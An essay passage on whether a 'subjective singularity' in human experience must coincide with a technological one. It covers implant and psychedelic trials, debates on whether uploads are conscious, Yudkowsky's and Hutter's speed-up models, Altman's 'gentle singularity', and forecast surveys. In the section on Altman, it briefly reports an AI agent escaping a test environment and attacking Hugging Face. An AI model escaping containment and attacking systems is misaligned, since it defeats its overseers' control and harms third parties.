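Existing methods of improving thought have a similar problem. Matthews (2023), in *Transparent Minds in Science Fiction*, cites a review which found that drugs, training and stimulation that improve one mental ability often do nothing for others or make them worse. The effects also vary from person to person. Feeling and intelligence can therefore each change without the other, though an engineer might find it difficult to change only one.

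A transformed emotional life could also be narrower than an ordinary one. In the 2026 essay, Pearce predicts that the blissful descendants he imagines will choose not to understand suffering, because a full understanding would drive anybody mad. They would not know what grief was, although they would feel pleasures that nobody can now imagine. He doubts that a depressive who became superhappy would still be the same person, especially after the unhappy memories had gone. "You'll become a different creature," he writes, but he doesn't think this matters.

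How the change happens matters somewhat to whether human experience has changed or been replaced. A person who edits a living brain over many years at least keeps the same brain and body, and most of their memories from one month to the next. That makes survival easier to believe in than after destructive uploading. By Pearce's account, though, someone could go through a long series of changes, each quite acceptable, and end up with almost nothing in common with the person who started.

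### What implants, stimulation and drugs have achieved

Recent human trials have had much more modest results. One of the most impressive concerns PRIMA, an implant for people who have lost their central vision to age-related macular degeneration. Surgeons place a chip two millimetres square beneath the retina to take over from dead light-sensitive cells. Special glasses project near-infrared light onto the chip, which stimulates the surviving retinal cells. In October 2025, Scientific American reported on a trial with 38 patients.

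After a year, the researchers could assess 32 of them. According to NZ Optics' *Implant restores sight in AMD trial*, 26 had improved by at least 0.2 logMAR, or two lines on a standard eye chart, which is enough to make out detail about 1.6 times finer. Those 26 were 81 per cent of the people assessed, or 68 per cent of all 38 if the implant failed in everyone who missed the assessment. Stanford Medicine's *Eye prosthesis is the first to restore sight lost to macular degeneration* adds that 27 could read again. With the device's zoom and contrast settings, some read at the equivalent of 20/42, a little under half as sharp as normal sight.

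For these patients the change was enormous, but PRIMA gave them back a sense they had used for most of their lives. They still had to learn to interpret its artificial signals, and they did so in old age. A wholly new sense would require the same kind of learning, but it would be harder to acquire because it would lack PRIMA's advantage of using the ordinary route from the eye to parts of the brain that have processed vision for decades.

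Stimulation has had less success with mood. In a trial published in *Brain Stimulation* in 2025, Charles Conway and colleagues implanted devices that stimulate the vagus nerve in the neck in 493 people whose depression had resisted several treatments. They switched the device on for about half of the patients and compared them with the rest over twelve months. The groups did not differ significantly on the main measure, the time patients spent with far milder symptoms, though some secondary measures favoured stimulation. Pearce's programme begins with reliable control of mood in healthy people, whereas these researchers were trying to bring very unhappy people closer to an ordinary mood, and had mixed results.

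Drugs can produce very strange experiences, but only briefly. In *JAMA* in September 2025, Reid Robison and colleagues described a trial in which 198 adults with an anxiety disorder took a single dose of LSD or a placebo. Nearly everyone who took 100 micrograms of LSD reported changes in what they saw, which wore off within the day. Four weeks later, anxiety had fallen by about five points more in this group than in the placebo group, on a scale from 0 to 56, and the benefit remained at twelve weeks, when the trial ended.

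The lasting effects in these trials were familiar experiences, such as reading and feeling less anxious, while the unfamiliar experiences did not last. A radical change would have to be both unfamiliar and lasting, and reach far more people than the few hundred in a typical trial.

Some writers set a lower standard for a singularity. Futurism reported a warning from two philosophers, Sandy Boucher and John Kendall Hawkins, that brain implants are the first step towards a singularity in which people can no longer function without machines. They say that this "could change us irrevocably" even if the machines never become sentient or take control. Such a change in people would not require superior machines. But people can depend on something without it transforming their experience, as people with type 1 diabetes depend on insulin.

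### Whether an upload would feel anything

Uploading might change human experience much more than drugs or implants could, but only if the upload were conscious. Biological theories of consciousness hold that only living things can be conscious, while functionalist theories hold that anything with the right causal organisation can be, whatever it is made of. Chalmers favours functionalism. He grants that nobody knows how silicon could produce consciousness, or how neurons could, and he sees no difference between them that would explain why only neurons do.

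His main argument uses a case of gradual uploading, in which surgeons replace a man's neurons one at a time with devices that respond to every input exactly as the neurons did. The man's behaviour therefore stays the same, and he still says he is conscious. If the finished machine nevertheless feels nothing, his experience must have either stopped suddenly or faded away.

If the man's consciousness stopped suddenly, replacing a single neuron ended all of it, which Chalmers finds very hard to believe. Surgeons could also replace that neuron in ten smaller steps, and the same question would arise about each step. If his consciousness faded, then at some point he saw the world in black and white while sincerely describing a scarlet sunset. He was reasoning perfectly well but was badly wrong about his own experience. Chalmers thinks it far more plausible that the man stays fully conscious throughout.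 His further argument, "dancing qualia", is meant to show that the kind of experience the man has would also stay the same.

The philosopher John Searle disagrees and thinks the man's experience would gradually vanish. Özkural (2018), in *What Is It Like to Be a Brain Simulation?*, contrasts his view with that of the AI researchers Hans Moravec and Marvin Minsky, who think nothing would change. In one of Searle's versions, the patient feels himself going blind and tries to say so, but hears his own voice calmly describing what is in front of him. But trying to speak is something a brain does. If every device does exactly what the neuron it replaced did, no part of the brain is left to make the attempt.

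Özkural gives a better answer to Chalmers. He thinks a simulated brain would probably have experiences, but with a different "texture", because the underlying physical states would be different. He compares it to copying a 35-millimetre film into a digital file, which keeps the pictures but changes the medium. The upload would never notice the change, because to remember how red used to look, it would have to recreate the earlier state in the new texture, and so past and present would always seem to match.

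This weakens the argument about fading, because it shows how a person could reason perfectly and still miss a change in their own experience. The explanation works best for changes in overall quality. Faulty comparison with a memory does not explain why a man who sees grey would report scarlet, because he is also mistaken about the present. Matthews describes a Greg Egan story, "Learning to Be Me", about a similar doubt. A small computer in the narrator's head learns to imitate his brain and eventually replaces it. Before the switch, he fears that being the computer will not feel like being human. Afterwards he is content, but he no longer knows exactly what being his old self was like.

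Özkural also points out that anaesthetics and psychedelic drugs alter experience by altering the brain's chemistry, so a device that copied only electrical signals might leave something out. Chalmers can accept this, because his replacements also copy chemical processes that affect what the brain does. The two still disagree about whether the material itself matters once everything it does has been copied. Behavioural tests could not settle this, because the upload would give the same answers either way.

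Both assume that a computer can reproduce what a brain does. Pearce doubts even this, because of the binding problem, and predicts that people will never upload their minds. These views have very different consequences if many people upload, or try to.

| View | What uploading does to experience | Whether uploading alone would be a radical change |
|---|---|---|
| Chalmers | Leaves it the same | No |
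| Özkural | Gives it a different texture, which the upload cannot notice | Perhaps, though nobody could report it |
| Searle | Ends it | No, because nobody is left to have the new experience |
| Pearce | Nothing, since no computer could emulate a conscious mind | The question does not arise |

If Searle is right that an upload would not be conscious, destructive uploading ends a person's experience rather than transforming it. Chalmers thinks Searle is wrong, but agrees that if only an unconscious upload of him remained, he would arguably not exist at all. On Searle's view, if a billion people uploaded destructively, they would all die. Their uploads might still describe marvellous new forms of joy, and an observer who relied on those reports would wrongly conclude that a subjective singularity had taken place.

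### What could change after uploading

If Chalmers is right, the radical changes would come from later editing, and emotion is an obvious place to start. In Dennis Taylor's novel *We Are Legion (We Are Bob)*, another of Matthews's examples, an uploaded man has a switch that suppresses strong feeling. Using it makes his decisions cooler, but he finds that he needs his emotions back to recover his drive and moral bearings. Though fictional, the example illustrates why emotion and judgement might be hard to edit separately, even in software.

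Engineers could also add senses. Bats find their way by sonar, and it is hard for a person to imagine what that is like. Özkural thinks the obstacle is mainly technological, and that surgeons might one day grow the necessary circuit in a human brain and connect it to sonar equipment in the body. In an upload, the circuit would be software. Once it worked for one upload, engineers could adapt it for others without surgery and remove it from anyone who disliked it. The main effect of uploading on experience might therefore be to let later changes spread quickly.

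Pearce regards sonar as an easy case. Bats already use it to find things, so people who acquired it could point to the same wall and agree on words for what they sensed. Most of the experiences he has in mind would have no such use, and people would struggle to describe them even to each other. He imagines a community of people born blind, one of whom takes a drug that produces visions. That person is right to think seeing is important but can't explain why, and the account sounds like madness to the others. People with unaltered minds might likewise be unable to judge whether a subjective singularity had happened to their neighbours.

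Running an upload faster would also make the outside world seem to slow down. Its own thoughts would seem to pass at their usual pace, because everything in its mind would have sped up together. If the upload ran at a thousand times human speed, a friend with an ordinary brain who took three seconds to say good morning would seem to take fifty minutes.

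## How fast change looks from inside and outside

Subjective time, or time as a mind experiences it, can differ from clock time. To an uploaded mind that thinks a thousand times faster than its human friend, the friend's three-second greeting would seem to take fifty minutes. A technological singularity could likewise seem sudden to people who keep thinking at the same speed but ordinary to minds that speed up with it.

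### The speed explosion

Chalmers uses "speed explosion" for runaway growth in how fast machines think, as opposed to how well, and credits the argument to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, assumed that the cost of computing halves every four years while people do all the research, and that progress speeds up in proportion to the number of researchers, human or artificial. In his equations

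dc/dt = Rx

d(ln x)/dt = Ac, with A = (ln 2)/4

c is the size of the research community, x is the computing power that a dollar buys, and R is the yearly spending on artificial researchers. Both c and x start at 1, where c = 1 stands for the human community of computer scientists.

Spending adds researchers, and the extra researchers make each later dollar buy more, so the community's capacity, c, reaches infinity at a finite date. If a year's spending at the starting price buys a tenth of the human community's capacity, c reaches infinity in about 11 years. With a tenth of that budget, it takes about 21. Solomonoff thought the infinity meant that the equations break down, but he still expected the community to grow at least a hundredfold within the 11 years.

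He measured all this in calendar time, as people outside the machines would. A research community a hundred times larger might make a century's worth of discoveries in one year. He asked his readers to imagine relativity, cars, aircraft, quantum mechanics, lasers and computers all arriving together, though a person can need years to understand any one of them.

Yudkowsky brought in subjective time in a 1996 article that Chalmers quotes. He supposed that computing speed doubles every two years of work by the designers. Once the designers are machines running on those computers, each doubling also makes the designers twice as fast. After machines reach human level, the first doubling takes two calendar years, the next takes one, and the one after that takes six months:

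2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 2/(1 − 1/2) = 4

After n doublings, 4(1 − 1/2ⁿ) calendar years have passed and the machines have lived through 2n years.

| Doublings | Speed compared with a person | Years the machines have lived | Calendar time left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times | 2 | 2 years |
| 5 | 32 times | 10 | 6.5 weeks |
| 10 | 1,024 times | 20 | 34 hours |
| 20 | About a million times | 40 | 2 minutes |
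| 30 | About a billion times | 60 | 0.12 seconds |

A biological person beside the machines lives through four years. For the first two, she can work with them as an equal. The twelfth doubling comes about eight and a half hours before the end, so if she then sleeps for nine hours, she misses all the later ones. The machines, by contrast, live through two years for every doubling.

Speed alone would not make the machines more intelligent, but Chalmers considers a case in which each generation is both twice as fast and 10 per cent more intelligent than the last. After 20 generations, the machines would be about a million times faster and 1.1²⁰, or 6.7, times as intelligent, if intelligence can be measured that way. A person beside them would see the whole increase within four years, while the machines would experience a 10 per cent improvement every two years for four decades. Chalmers expects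 the laws of physics to stop the series before speed becomes infinite, but the contrast would be almost as great if it stopped after 20 doublings.

Yudkowsky later marked the article as obsolete. One difficulty is that chips take time to manufacture. Suppose a factory needs a month to make each generation and the machines can't shorten that time. Twenty doublings would then take about five years and eight months. After the tenth, the machines would design the next chip in 17 hours by the clock and then wait 85 years of their own time for the factory to make it. People outside would see computers double in speed almost every month, while the machines would feel that progress had nearly stopped.

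Faster computers also help less when the designers are people. In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky imagined giving Intel's engineers sealed computers from ten years in the future. He thought it would be badly wrong to expect chips to improve ten times faster as a result, because the engineers' brains would run at the same speed as before.

### Hutter's insiders and outsiders

In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), the computer scientist Marcus Hutter imagined a virtual world whose inhabitants are software, perhaps uploaded people. He examined what these "insiders" could observe, and what "outsiders" could observe if they were biological humans who watched without speeding up themselves. The insiders' experience depends on how their world uses its growing supply of computing power.

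If the extra power speeds up everything in the virtual world equally, the inhabitants can't tell, because their thoughts and clocks speed up by the same factor. They would notice only if they could see the outside world, which would seem to slow down. If their speed rose as in Yudkowsky's series, an endless future for them would fit into a finite time outside, and the outside world would seem to slow almost to a halt. Hutter compares this to a black hole in reverse. An astronaut who falls into a black hole reaches the centre in a finite time by her own watch, but a distant observer sees her move ever more slowly and never quite disappear.

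If the extra power supports more inhabitants instead, no individual thinks any faster. The society might invent more each calendar year, and someone who saw it as a single organism might call this an intelligence explosion, but no inhabitant would experience one. Even the society as a whole might not become more intelligent, because Hutter sees no clear sign that decisions become more intelligent as more individuals take part in them.

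Insiders would notice more if the speed-up were uneven. An insider who runs faster than its surroundings has more time to think about what it sees, but learns fewer new facts per hour of its own time. If the surroundings speed up instead, it gets more facts than it has time to think about. Hutter admits that all these cases are caricatures, and that a real virtual world would probably contain both fast and slow minds. The slow ones could then watch the fast ones get further ahead, much as biological people would.

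Outsiders would see life inside speed up until they could no longer follow it. For a while, they could make recordings and play them in slow motion, but they would fall further behind. If the inside world ran a thousand times faster than ours, an hour's recording would take nearly six weeks to watch. Later their equipment would fail to keep up, and they could measure only coarse physical properties, such as the computers' heat output. Hutter doubts that they would still connect these measurements with intelligence. Perfectly compressed data look like random noise, so a very advanced society might too. The insiders could explain themselves, but only as fast as a human brain can take things in.

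This assumes that the insiders make better computers from a fixed amount of matter. If they kept turning more matter into computers, outsiders would certainly notice, because the two groups would be competing for resources. Hutter expects that the outsiders would lose and might not survive.

He also asks whether an intelligence explosion has really happened if neither side experiences one. If everything speeds up equally, no explosion has happened, because the insiders are faster but no more intelligent. If they had become more intelligent, the explosion would be real even if nobody felt it, and they could detect it by retaking an old exam and comparing the marks. An equal speed-up also leaves the insiders' experience unchanged, so faster processors alone could not give them a subjective singularity.

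### Steady progress that looks like a leap

In Yudkowsky's series, the machines speed up in calendar time. Sandberg describes how people could see a sudden leap even without such a speed-up. In his model of machines overtaking people, machine intelligence rises by the same amount every year, but people are less sensitive to differences below the human level than to differences near it. They may see little difference between a program as clever as a worm and one as clever as a mouse, but a great difference between a struggling student and a brilliant one. Sandberg represents this by letting apparent intelligence grow as e^(a+bt), where a + bt is the real level at time t.

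Suppose machines start at zero and gain one unit of intelligence a year, and the human level is 10. After five years they are halfway to the human level but seem only 0.7 per cent as intelligent as a person. After nine years they seem 37 per cent as intelligent, and after eleven they seem 2.7 times as intelligent. Observers would remember years of failure followed by a revolution, even though the machines improved by the same amount every year.

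But Sandberg adds that a machine's ability to affect the world may follow the same curve as its apparent intelligence. A program that can do nine-tenths of an engineer's job may still need her beside it, but it can replace her once it can do the whole job. Steady progress would then produce a real leap in the machine's effects.

Alexander Chislenko, another contributor to Hanson's 1998 colloquium, preferred the term "Concept Horizon" to "Singularity" because a horizon depends on who is looking, people can reach it at many different points, and it keeps moving. He thought most people were already unable to understand where civilisation was going. To them, the future would look about as confusing as the present but would change faster. Damien Sullivan, who also took part, thought that progress looks most bewildering to people who imagine watching it while standing still, while those at the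 leading edge keep revising their picture of the world.

In an exchange with Kurzweil, Max More said he expected the passage from human to posthuman to be extremely fast "historically, if not subjectively". If it took 50 years, it would fill less than 0.02 per cent of the roughly 300,000 years our species has existed, but most of a person's adult life. Kurzweil replied that exponential growth never becomes infinite, though it may look infinite to someone who can't follow it. He expected people to enhance themselves and so understand changes that would baffle anyone today.

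If Kurzweil is right, people may be least aware of a singularity when the coincidence claim is true. The more closely their minds keep pace with the machines, the less of a break they will see. People who remain as they are will see the sharpest break, although their own experience will have changed least. Someone who suddenly finds the world incomprehensible therefore has some evidence of a technological singularity, but also a reason to think their own mind has not been through a subjective one.

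### Altman's gentle singularity

Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, is the best-known advocate of the view that people can live through a singularity without feeling a sudden change. In *The Gentle Singularity*, a blog post from June 2025, he wrote that humanity was "past the event horizon", but that the world was much less weird than one might expect. He gave the example that people are amazed when AI writes a beautiful paragraph, then soon wonder when it will write a novel. He thinks the singularity "happens bit by bit" in this way, and that exponential progress always looks vertical when looking forward and flat when looking back.

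Exponential growth looks the same from every point on the curve. If something doubles every year, it will always be 1,024 times larger in ten years, and ten years ago it was always less than a thousandth of its present size. Nobody can tell from how the growth looks, then, whether a singularity has begun. Yudkowsky's series is different because it has a definite end date.

Altman expected many people to go on living much as before. For them, a technological singularity would come without a subjective one. He expected others to "plug in" to brain-computer interfaces, but thought their merger with machines would happen slowly. His essay therefore gives little support to the claim that the two singularities must arrive together.

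In July 2026, Sam Altman told a podcast, "We are now, like, in the singularity." *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that he said this shortly after an agent running on two OpenAI models had escaped from a test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. But in December, *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* (Sanders, 2026) reported him saying that humanity was "on the eve of the singularity". These statements conflict unless the meaning of the word changed between them. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has placed humanity a little further back, "in the foothills", according to *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (Axios, 2026).

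Some critics think Altman had already changed the meaning of "singularity". Riemer and Peter (2026) argue in *Sam Altman says we're 'in the singularity' with AI* that the term has a precise meaning, which they take from Vinge: machines exceed human intelligence and improve themselves in an accelerating loop. In their view, present systems do neither. A model's parameters are fixed after training, so the model that broke into Hugging Face learned nothing from the break-in, and people have to start each new round of training. They also reject the idea of a single scale on which machines could overtake people.

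Altman's gradual process is far from the runaway change that Vinge expected. But "singularity" has never had one precise meaning. Sandberg lists nine, and Vinge's definition also covered enhanced people. Good's intelligence explosion doesn't require a machine that changes its own parameters while running, because a machine can design its successor. Riemer and Peter are more convincing when they say that people still start and direct the process. In 2025 Altman himself called AI's contribution to AI research a "larval version of recursive self-improvement".

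The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus complains in The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* that the executives who make such claims haven't defined what they mean. He points out that people can still switch the systems off, and he doubts that there will ever be a "single magic moment" that later generations regard as the singularity. Altman doesn't expect such a moment either, but he concludes that the singularity has begun, while Marcus concludes that it hasn't. Quiroz-Gutierrez notes that on Altman's view, people could treat every new capability as another sign that the transformation has arrived. If ordinary daily life doesn't count against the claim that the singularity has begun, it is hard to see what evidence would.

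Other critics accept that the change may be gradual but deny that it will be gentle. In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity* (2025), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz responds to Altman's suggestion that the 2030s may not be wildly different in the most important ways, because people will still love their families, play games and swim in lakes. People did all of this in 1000 BCE, so they could still do it in a future as different from the present as the present is from then. Mowshowitz thinks people have got used to AI mainly by ignoring much of what it can do. He also points out that people cannot adapt to some things, such as decapitation, and may be unable to adapt to competing with something far more capable than they are.

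He also doubts the slow merger. In chess, teams of people and computers could beat computers alone for a few years, but then the people no longer added anything. If other work goes the same way, people will have less reason to connect their brains to machines in order to stay useful, though they might still do it for pleasure or curiosity.

By December, Altman was less confident that change would stay manageable. He called for governments to limit how far AI may surpass human intelligence, so that people can still understand what is happening and predict the future. He thought the limit need not be permanent because "people will get smarter". If they did so by altering their brains, the limit would hold back AI until human minds had changed, bringing the two singularities closer together.

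### Changing without noticing

Altman may be right that living through the change will feel "impressive but manageable". But that feeling measures how well people adjust, and they can adjust to very large changes. His own metaphor of an event horizon illustrates the difference. An astronaut crossing the event horizon of a sufficiently large black hole notices nothing special, but she can never come back.

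People can also notice an enormous change without changing much themselves. The woman who slept through the last doublings would wake to machines she could no longer understand, but she would have the same brain as the night before. Her shock would be a familiar human emotion.

A subjective singularity could be much harder for the people inside it to detect. Suppose an implant makes someone's everyday happiness 0.5 per cent more intense each month, which is too little to notice. After 20 years, it would be about 3.3 times as intense (1.005²⁴⁰). If such implants kept changing most of humanity until their experience was radically different, a subjective singularity would have occurred, although nobody could name the month when it happened.

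Memory might not reveal the change, just as it might not for Özkural's uploads. Diaries from before the implant and comparisons with people who had refused it would help, but neither would settle what the new happiness felt like. If the change were reversible, volunteers could switch the implant off for a week and then describe the difference. An upload could go further by restoring a saved copy of its earlier self, and the two could compare their experiences of the same piece of music.

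## What separating the two events does to forecasts

Forecasts of the singularity usually give a single year. If superior machines and transformed human minds can arrive decades apart, readers need to know which one the year refers to, or they can't tell whether the forecast came true.

### Kurzweil's and Vinge's dates

Ray Kurzweil told Science Friday that in 1999 he had predicted that a machine would pass the Turing test, by passing for human in conversation, by 2029. It would also reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), "where basically a computer can do anything a human can do". He dates the singularity to 2045. The Hungarian news story *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint* (ma.hu, 2026) reports that in September he still stood by his forecast.

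According to the publisher's summary of Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Nearer*, AI becomes superintelligent during the 2030s, "vastly outstripping our capabilities by almost every measure", and by 2045 people can connect their brains directly to it, which expands both their intelligence and their consciousness. The technological singularity, in the sense used here, is the event of the 2030s, because it requires machines far superior to people. Kurzweil's earlier date for human-level AI does not meet that standard, and the event of 2045 is a merger. On this timetable, the technological singularity comes roughly six to fifteen years before the subjective one, even though Kurzweil is the best-known advocate of the view that the two are a single process.

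Kurzweil also describes 2045 as the point "where we no longer have control of AI" in BBC Science Focus' *Here's how strange 2050 will be*. Losing control of AI and merging with it could each happen without the other. If people had lost control by 2045 but nobody had merged with AI, Kurzweil would be right by one of his descriptions and wrong by the other.

Vinge's forecast is harder to score because his 1993 essay is inconsistent about what had to happen and by when. In the body of the essay, he expected the creation of greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, and added that he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. In 2003 he still thought the range reasonable. But in the abstract of the original version, *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity* (1993), he predicted only "the technological means to create superhuman intelligence" within thirty years, with the end of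 the human era shortly after. The thirty years ended in March 2023.

| What had to happen | Deadline | Score in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A person with a computer outperforms any unaided person | 2023 | Right, and arguably true already in 1993 |
| Engineers have the means to create superhuman intelligence | 2023 | Unsettled |
| A machine surpasses people at some of the hardest intellectual work | 2030 | Right |
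| A non-human intelligence far superior to people exists | 2023 | Wrong |
| The same | 2030 | Open |

The first line is more reasonable than it looks. Vinge counted close links between people and computers as a route to superhuman intelligence, and he wrote that somebody with a PhD and a good workstation could probably get full marks on any existing written intelligence test. The second is unsettled because nobody can show that the means existed in 2023 until somebody builds a superhuman intelligence. Historians could then ask whether the methods of 2023 would have been enough, given more computers.

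After a run of mathematical results in November, including the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) concluded that "the threshold has clearly been crossed". It also concluded that "we are not yet in a post-human Singularity", because human researchers still set the agenda and supply the first strategies. These conclusions are compatible only because they concern different thresholds.

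None of the lines in the table requires a change in human experience. Vinge's forecast could therefore come true without a subjective singularity, or with one if the superior intelligence came from altered people. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) recounts that Vinge had written in 1983 that the process leading to the singularity "cannot yet be predicted" but was "not important". The process may be unimportant if the only question is when a superior intelligence will exist, but it matters a great deal to anyone who also wants to know what happens to human minds.

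Fisher and Severini also describe a much older forecast, made in 1909 by the historian Henry Adams. He started from the growth of coal extraction, extended his law of acceleration to thought, and predicted that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Adams described the shape of a curve but did not name an event, so it is hard to say what people should have looked for in 2025.

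### What neuroscientists and AI forecasters expect

The best survey evidence on uploading comes from neuroscientists. In *What are memories made of?*, Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025) report a survey they ran between August and October 2024. They received responses from 33 researchers who study the physical traces of memory and 279 people listed in the abstracts of a conference on computational and systems neuroscience. Of these 312 respondents, 230 finished the questionnaire.

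Most of the survey concerned memory, but one question was about when somebody would first emulate the whole brain of a worm (*C. elegans*), a mouse and a human. An emulation counted only if nobody could tell its behaviour from the original's. For each species, respondents gave the years by which they were 10, 50 and 90 per cent confident it would happen. The table shows the median answers.

| Species | 10% confident | 50% confident | 90% confident |
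|---|---|---|---|
| Worm | 2035 | 2045 | 2055 |
| Mouse | 2045 | 2065 | 2095 |
| Human | 2075 | 2125 | 2200 |

These dates are less exact than they look. Respondents had to round to one of twelve options: every tenth year from 2025 to 2095, then 2125, 2150, 2200 and "Never". Someone who expected a human emulation in either 2112 or 2135 would have chosen 2125. Fewer than one in eight of the people the researchers reached responded, and only about one in fourteen did in the much larger conference group. Some respondents commented that "emulation" was ambiguous. But the invitation described the survey only as being about the neuroscience of memory, so it probably did not attract mainly enthusiasts for uploading. Only about a tenth of respondents gave human emulation less than a 10 per cent chance of ever happening.

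The event in the survey question is also much smaller than a subjective singularity. A single emulation of one person would count, even if the brain came from somebody long dead. Respondents did not have to believe that the emulation would feel anything. A subjective singularity through uploading would require a large share of humanity to be uploaded, so it would come later than the first emulation. One through drugs, genetic changes or implants could come earlier, but the survey contains no date for that.

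AI forecasters give much earlier dates for a different event, the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI). The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a survey, run in April and May, of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of prediction). The survey defined AGI as a commercially available system that could outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047.

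The experts' dates for AGI are conditional. The institute first asked how likely it was that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and the median expert said 80 per cent. It then asked in what year this would happen, assuming that it does. The median answer was 2050, so the chance of AGI by 2050 is only about 0.8 × 0.5, or 40 per cent. The overall chance reaches 50 per cent when the conditional probability reaches 0.5/0.8, or 62.5 per cent. The experts' conditional 75 per cent date is 2065, so a straight line between the two dates puts that point in 2057 or 2058. This estimate is rough because it combines medians from separate questions. But the neuroscientists could answer "Never", so it is fairer to compare their 2125 with 2057 than with 2050.

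Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, expects much faster progress. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*, he defines minimal AGI as an agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. Full AGI covers the whole range of human thought, including the invention of new scientific theories, and he expects it three to six years after minimal AGI, or between 2031 and 2034 if minimal AGI comes in 2028. *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (Digg, November 2026) reports that he has since become more confident.

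Much of the difference between 2028 and 2050 comes from the definitions, since doing what most people can do is easier than outperforming nine out of ten professionals in every office job. But full AGI looks at least as hard as the institute's version, and Legg's dates for it are still more than fifteen years earlier than the panel's. Fisher and Severini argue that such disagreements often stem from nontechnical assumptions, such as how far ahead one can sensibly predict and what shape long-run progress takes.

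Legg places superintelligence beyond full AGI, so neither his forecast nor the panel's gives a date for a technological singularity. The 68 years between 2057 and 2125 are not an estimate of the lag between the two events, because 2057 is too early for a far superior machine and 2125 is too early for large-scale uploading.

### "Being human" in 2035

One group of experts appears to expect a transformation of human experience within a decade. The Imagining the Digital Future Center (2025) at Elon University surveyed 301 technology experts between December 2024 and February 2025. It asked how much people's "native operating systems and operations" would change by 2035 as they adapted to AI. About 61 per cent expected the change to be deep and meaningful or fundamental and revolutionary, while 6 per cent expected little or no change in the essence of being human. More experts expected harm than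 good for nine of twelve traits, including empathy, mental well-being and the willingness to think deeply. They were more hopeful about curiosity, decision-making and creativity.

The public was more pessimistic. Elon University's *Poll: Americans expect AI to harm many essential human abilities by 2035* reports a July 2025 survey of 1,005 American adults on the same twelve traits. For every trait, more people expected AI's effect to be negative than positive. For social and emotional intelligence, 55 per cent expected a negative effect and 9 per cent a positive one.

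The forecast of a revolution in being human by 2035 differs from the neuroscientists' 2125 mostly because it is about a different subject. Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Graphic* (2025) shows that the experts compared a "Humanity-Plus-AI future" with life before people had advanced AI tools. In Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Essays Part III*, Jonathan Grudin writes about personal debt and inequality, and Andy Opel about the climate and the loss of wage labour. A decline in empathy would certainly affect how people feel. But if it came from spending too much time with chatbots, people's brains would still be unaltered, and some people might recover by spending less time with them. All 301 experts could be right about 2035 without a subjective singularity having begun.

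### How superior AI could move the date for uploading

The neuroscientists' date might change a great deal if superior machines did most of the research. The earlier formula for the lag, L = F + W/k, gives a rough idea of how much. F is the number of years that can't be shortened, and W is the number of years of work that machines do k times faster.

Suppose, for illustration, that superior AI arrives in 2030. By the survey's median, 95 years of work would then remain before the first human emulation. If AI cannot speed up five of those years, F is 5 and W is 90. With k at 1, AI does not speed up the rest either, and the date stays at 2125. With k at 3, the remaining time is 5 + 30 = 35 years, which gives 2065, and a k of 3.6 gives 2060. With k at 10, the remaining time is 5 + 9 = 14 years, which gives 2044, a year before the merger Kurzweil predicts.

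The second row of the table shows what happens if 35 of the 95 years cannot be hurried.

| Years that cannot be hurried (F) | k = 1 | k = 3 | k = 10 | k = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2125 | 2065 | 2044 | 2038 |
| 35 | 2125 | 2085 | 2071 | 2067 |

All of these dates use the same survey answer and the same arrival date for AI, yet they range over 87 years. Nobody has measured F or k for human emulation, so two people who agree about when superior AI will arrive could disagree by decades about uploading without either making an obvious mistake.

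The calculation is also correct only if the respondents ignored superior AI. The question, as Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues print it, does not mention AI, but some respondents may have allowed for it anyway. For example, a respondent might have expected superior AI in 2060, thought it would make research ten times faster, and therefore answered 2125. With F still at 5, she must have believed that 600 years' worth of work would remain in 2060, since 600/10 + 5 = 65, and so 630 years' worth in 2030. If superior AI arrived in 2030 instead, the work would take 630/10 + 5 = 68 years, and she should change her answer to 2098. Applying the formula to her 2125 as though she had ignored AI gives 2044, which is 54 years too early by her own beliefs.

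The respondents also answered in 2024, and opinions about AI have changed since. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) tracks published AGI forecasts, and every forecaster in it who updated between January and April 2026 moved to an earlier date. A neuroscientist who took AI into account in 2024 might well give an earlier year today. The simplest remedy would be to ask each respondent for two dates, one assuming that no superior AI appears this century and one assuming that it arrives in 2030.

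### How to forecast the pair

Forecasters already ask questions of this form about AI. In a pilot study, METR (2025), an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, and the Forecasting Research Institute gave eight experts and ten superforecasters several hypothetical results from tests of AI's ability to do AI research, and asked how much progress would speed up and how society would change if each came true. The same approach would suit the two singularities, with the arrival of superior machines as the hypothetical result.

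Each event needs its own criterion. Setting one is hard even for the technological singularity because, as Sanders notes, no measurable threshold is generally accepted. Brian Jackson of Info-Tech Research Group told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a singularity would require people to lose control of AI, and AI to set its own goals and sustain itself. By that test, a machine that outperformed every scientist but still shut down when told to would not count, even though it would be far more intelligent than people. The institute avoided such disputes by counting AGI as having arrived when more than half of its panellists agree that it has.

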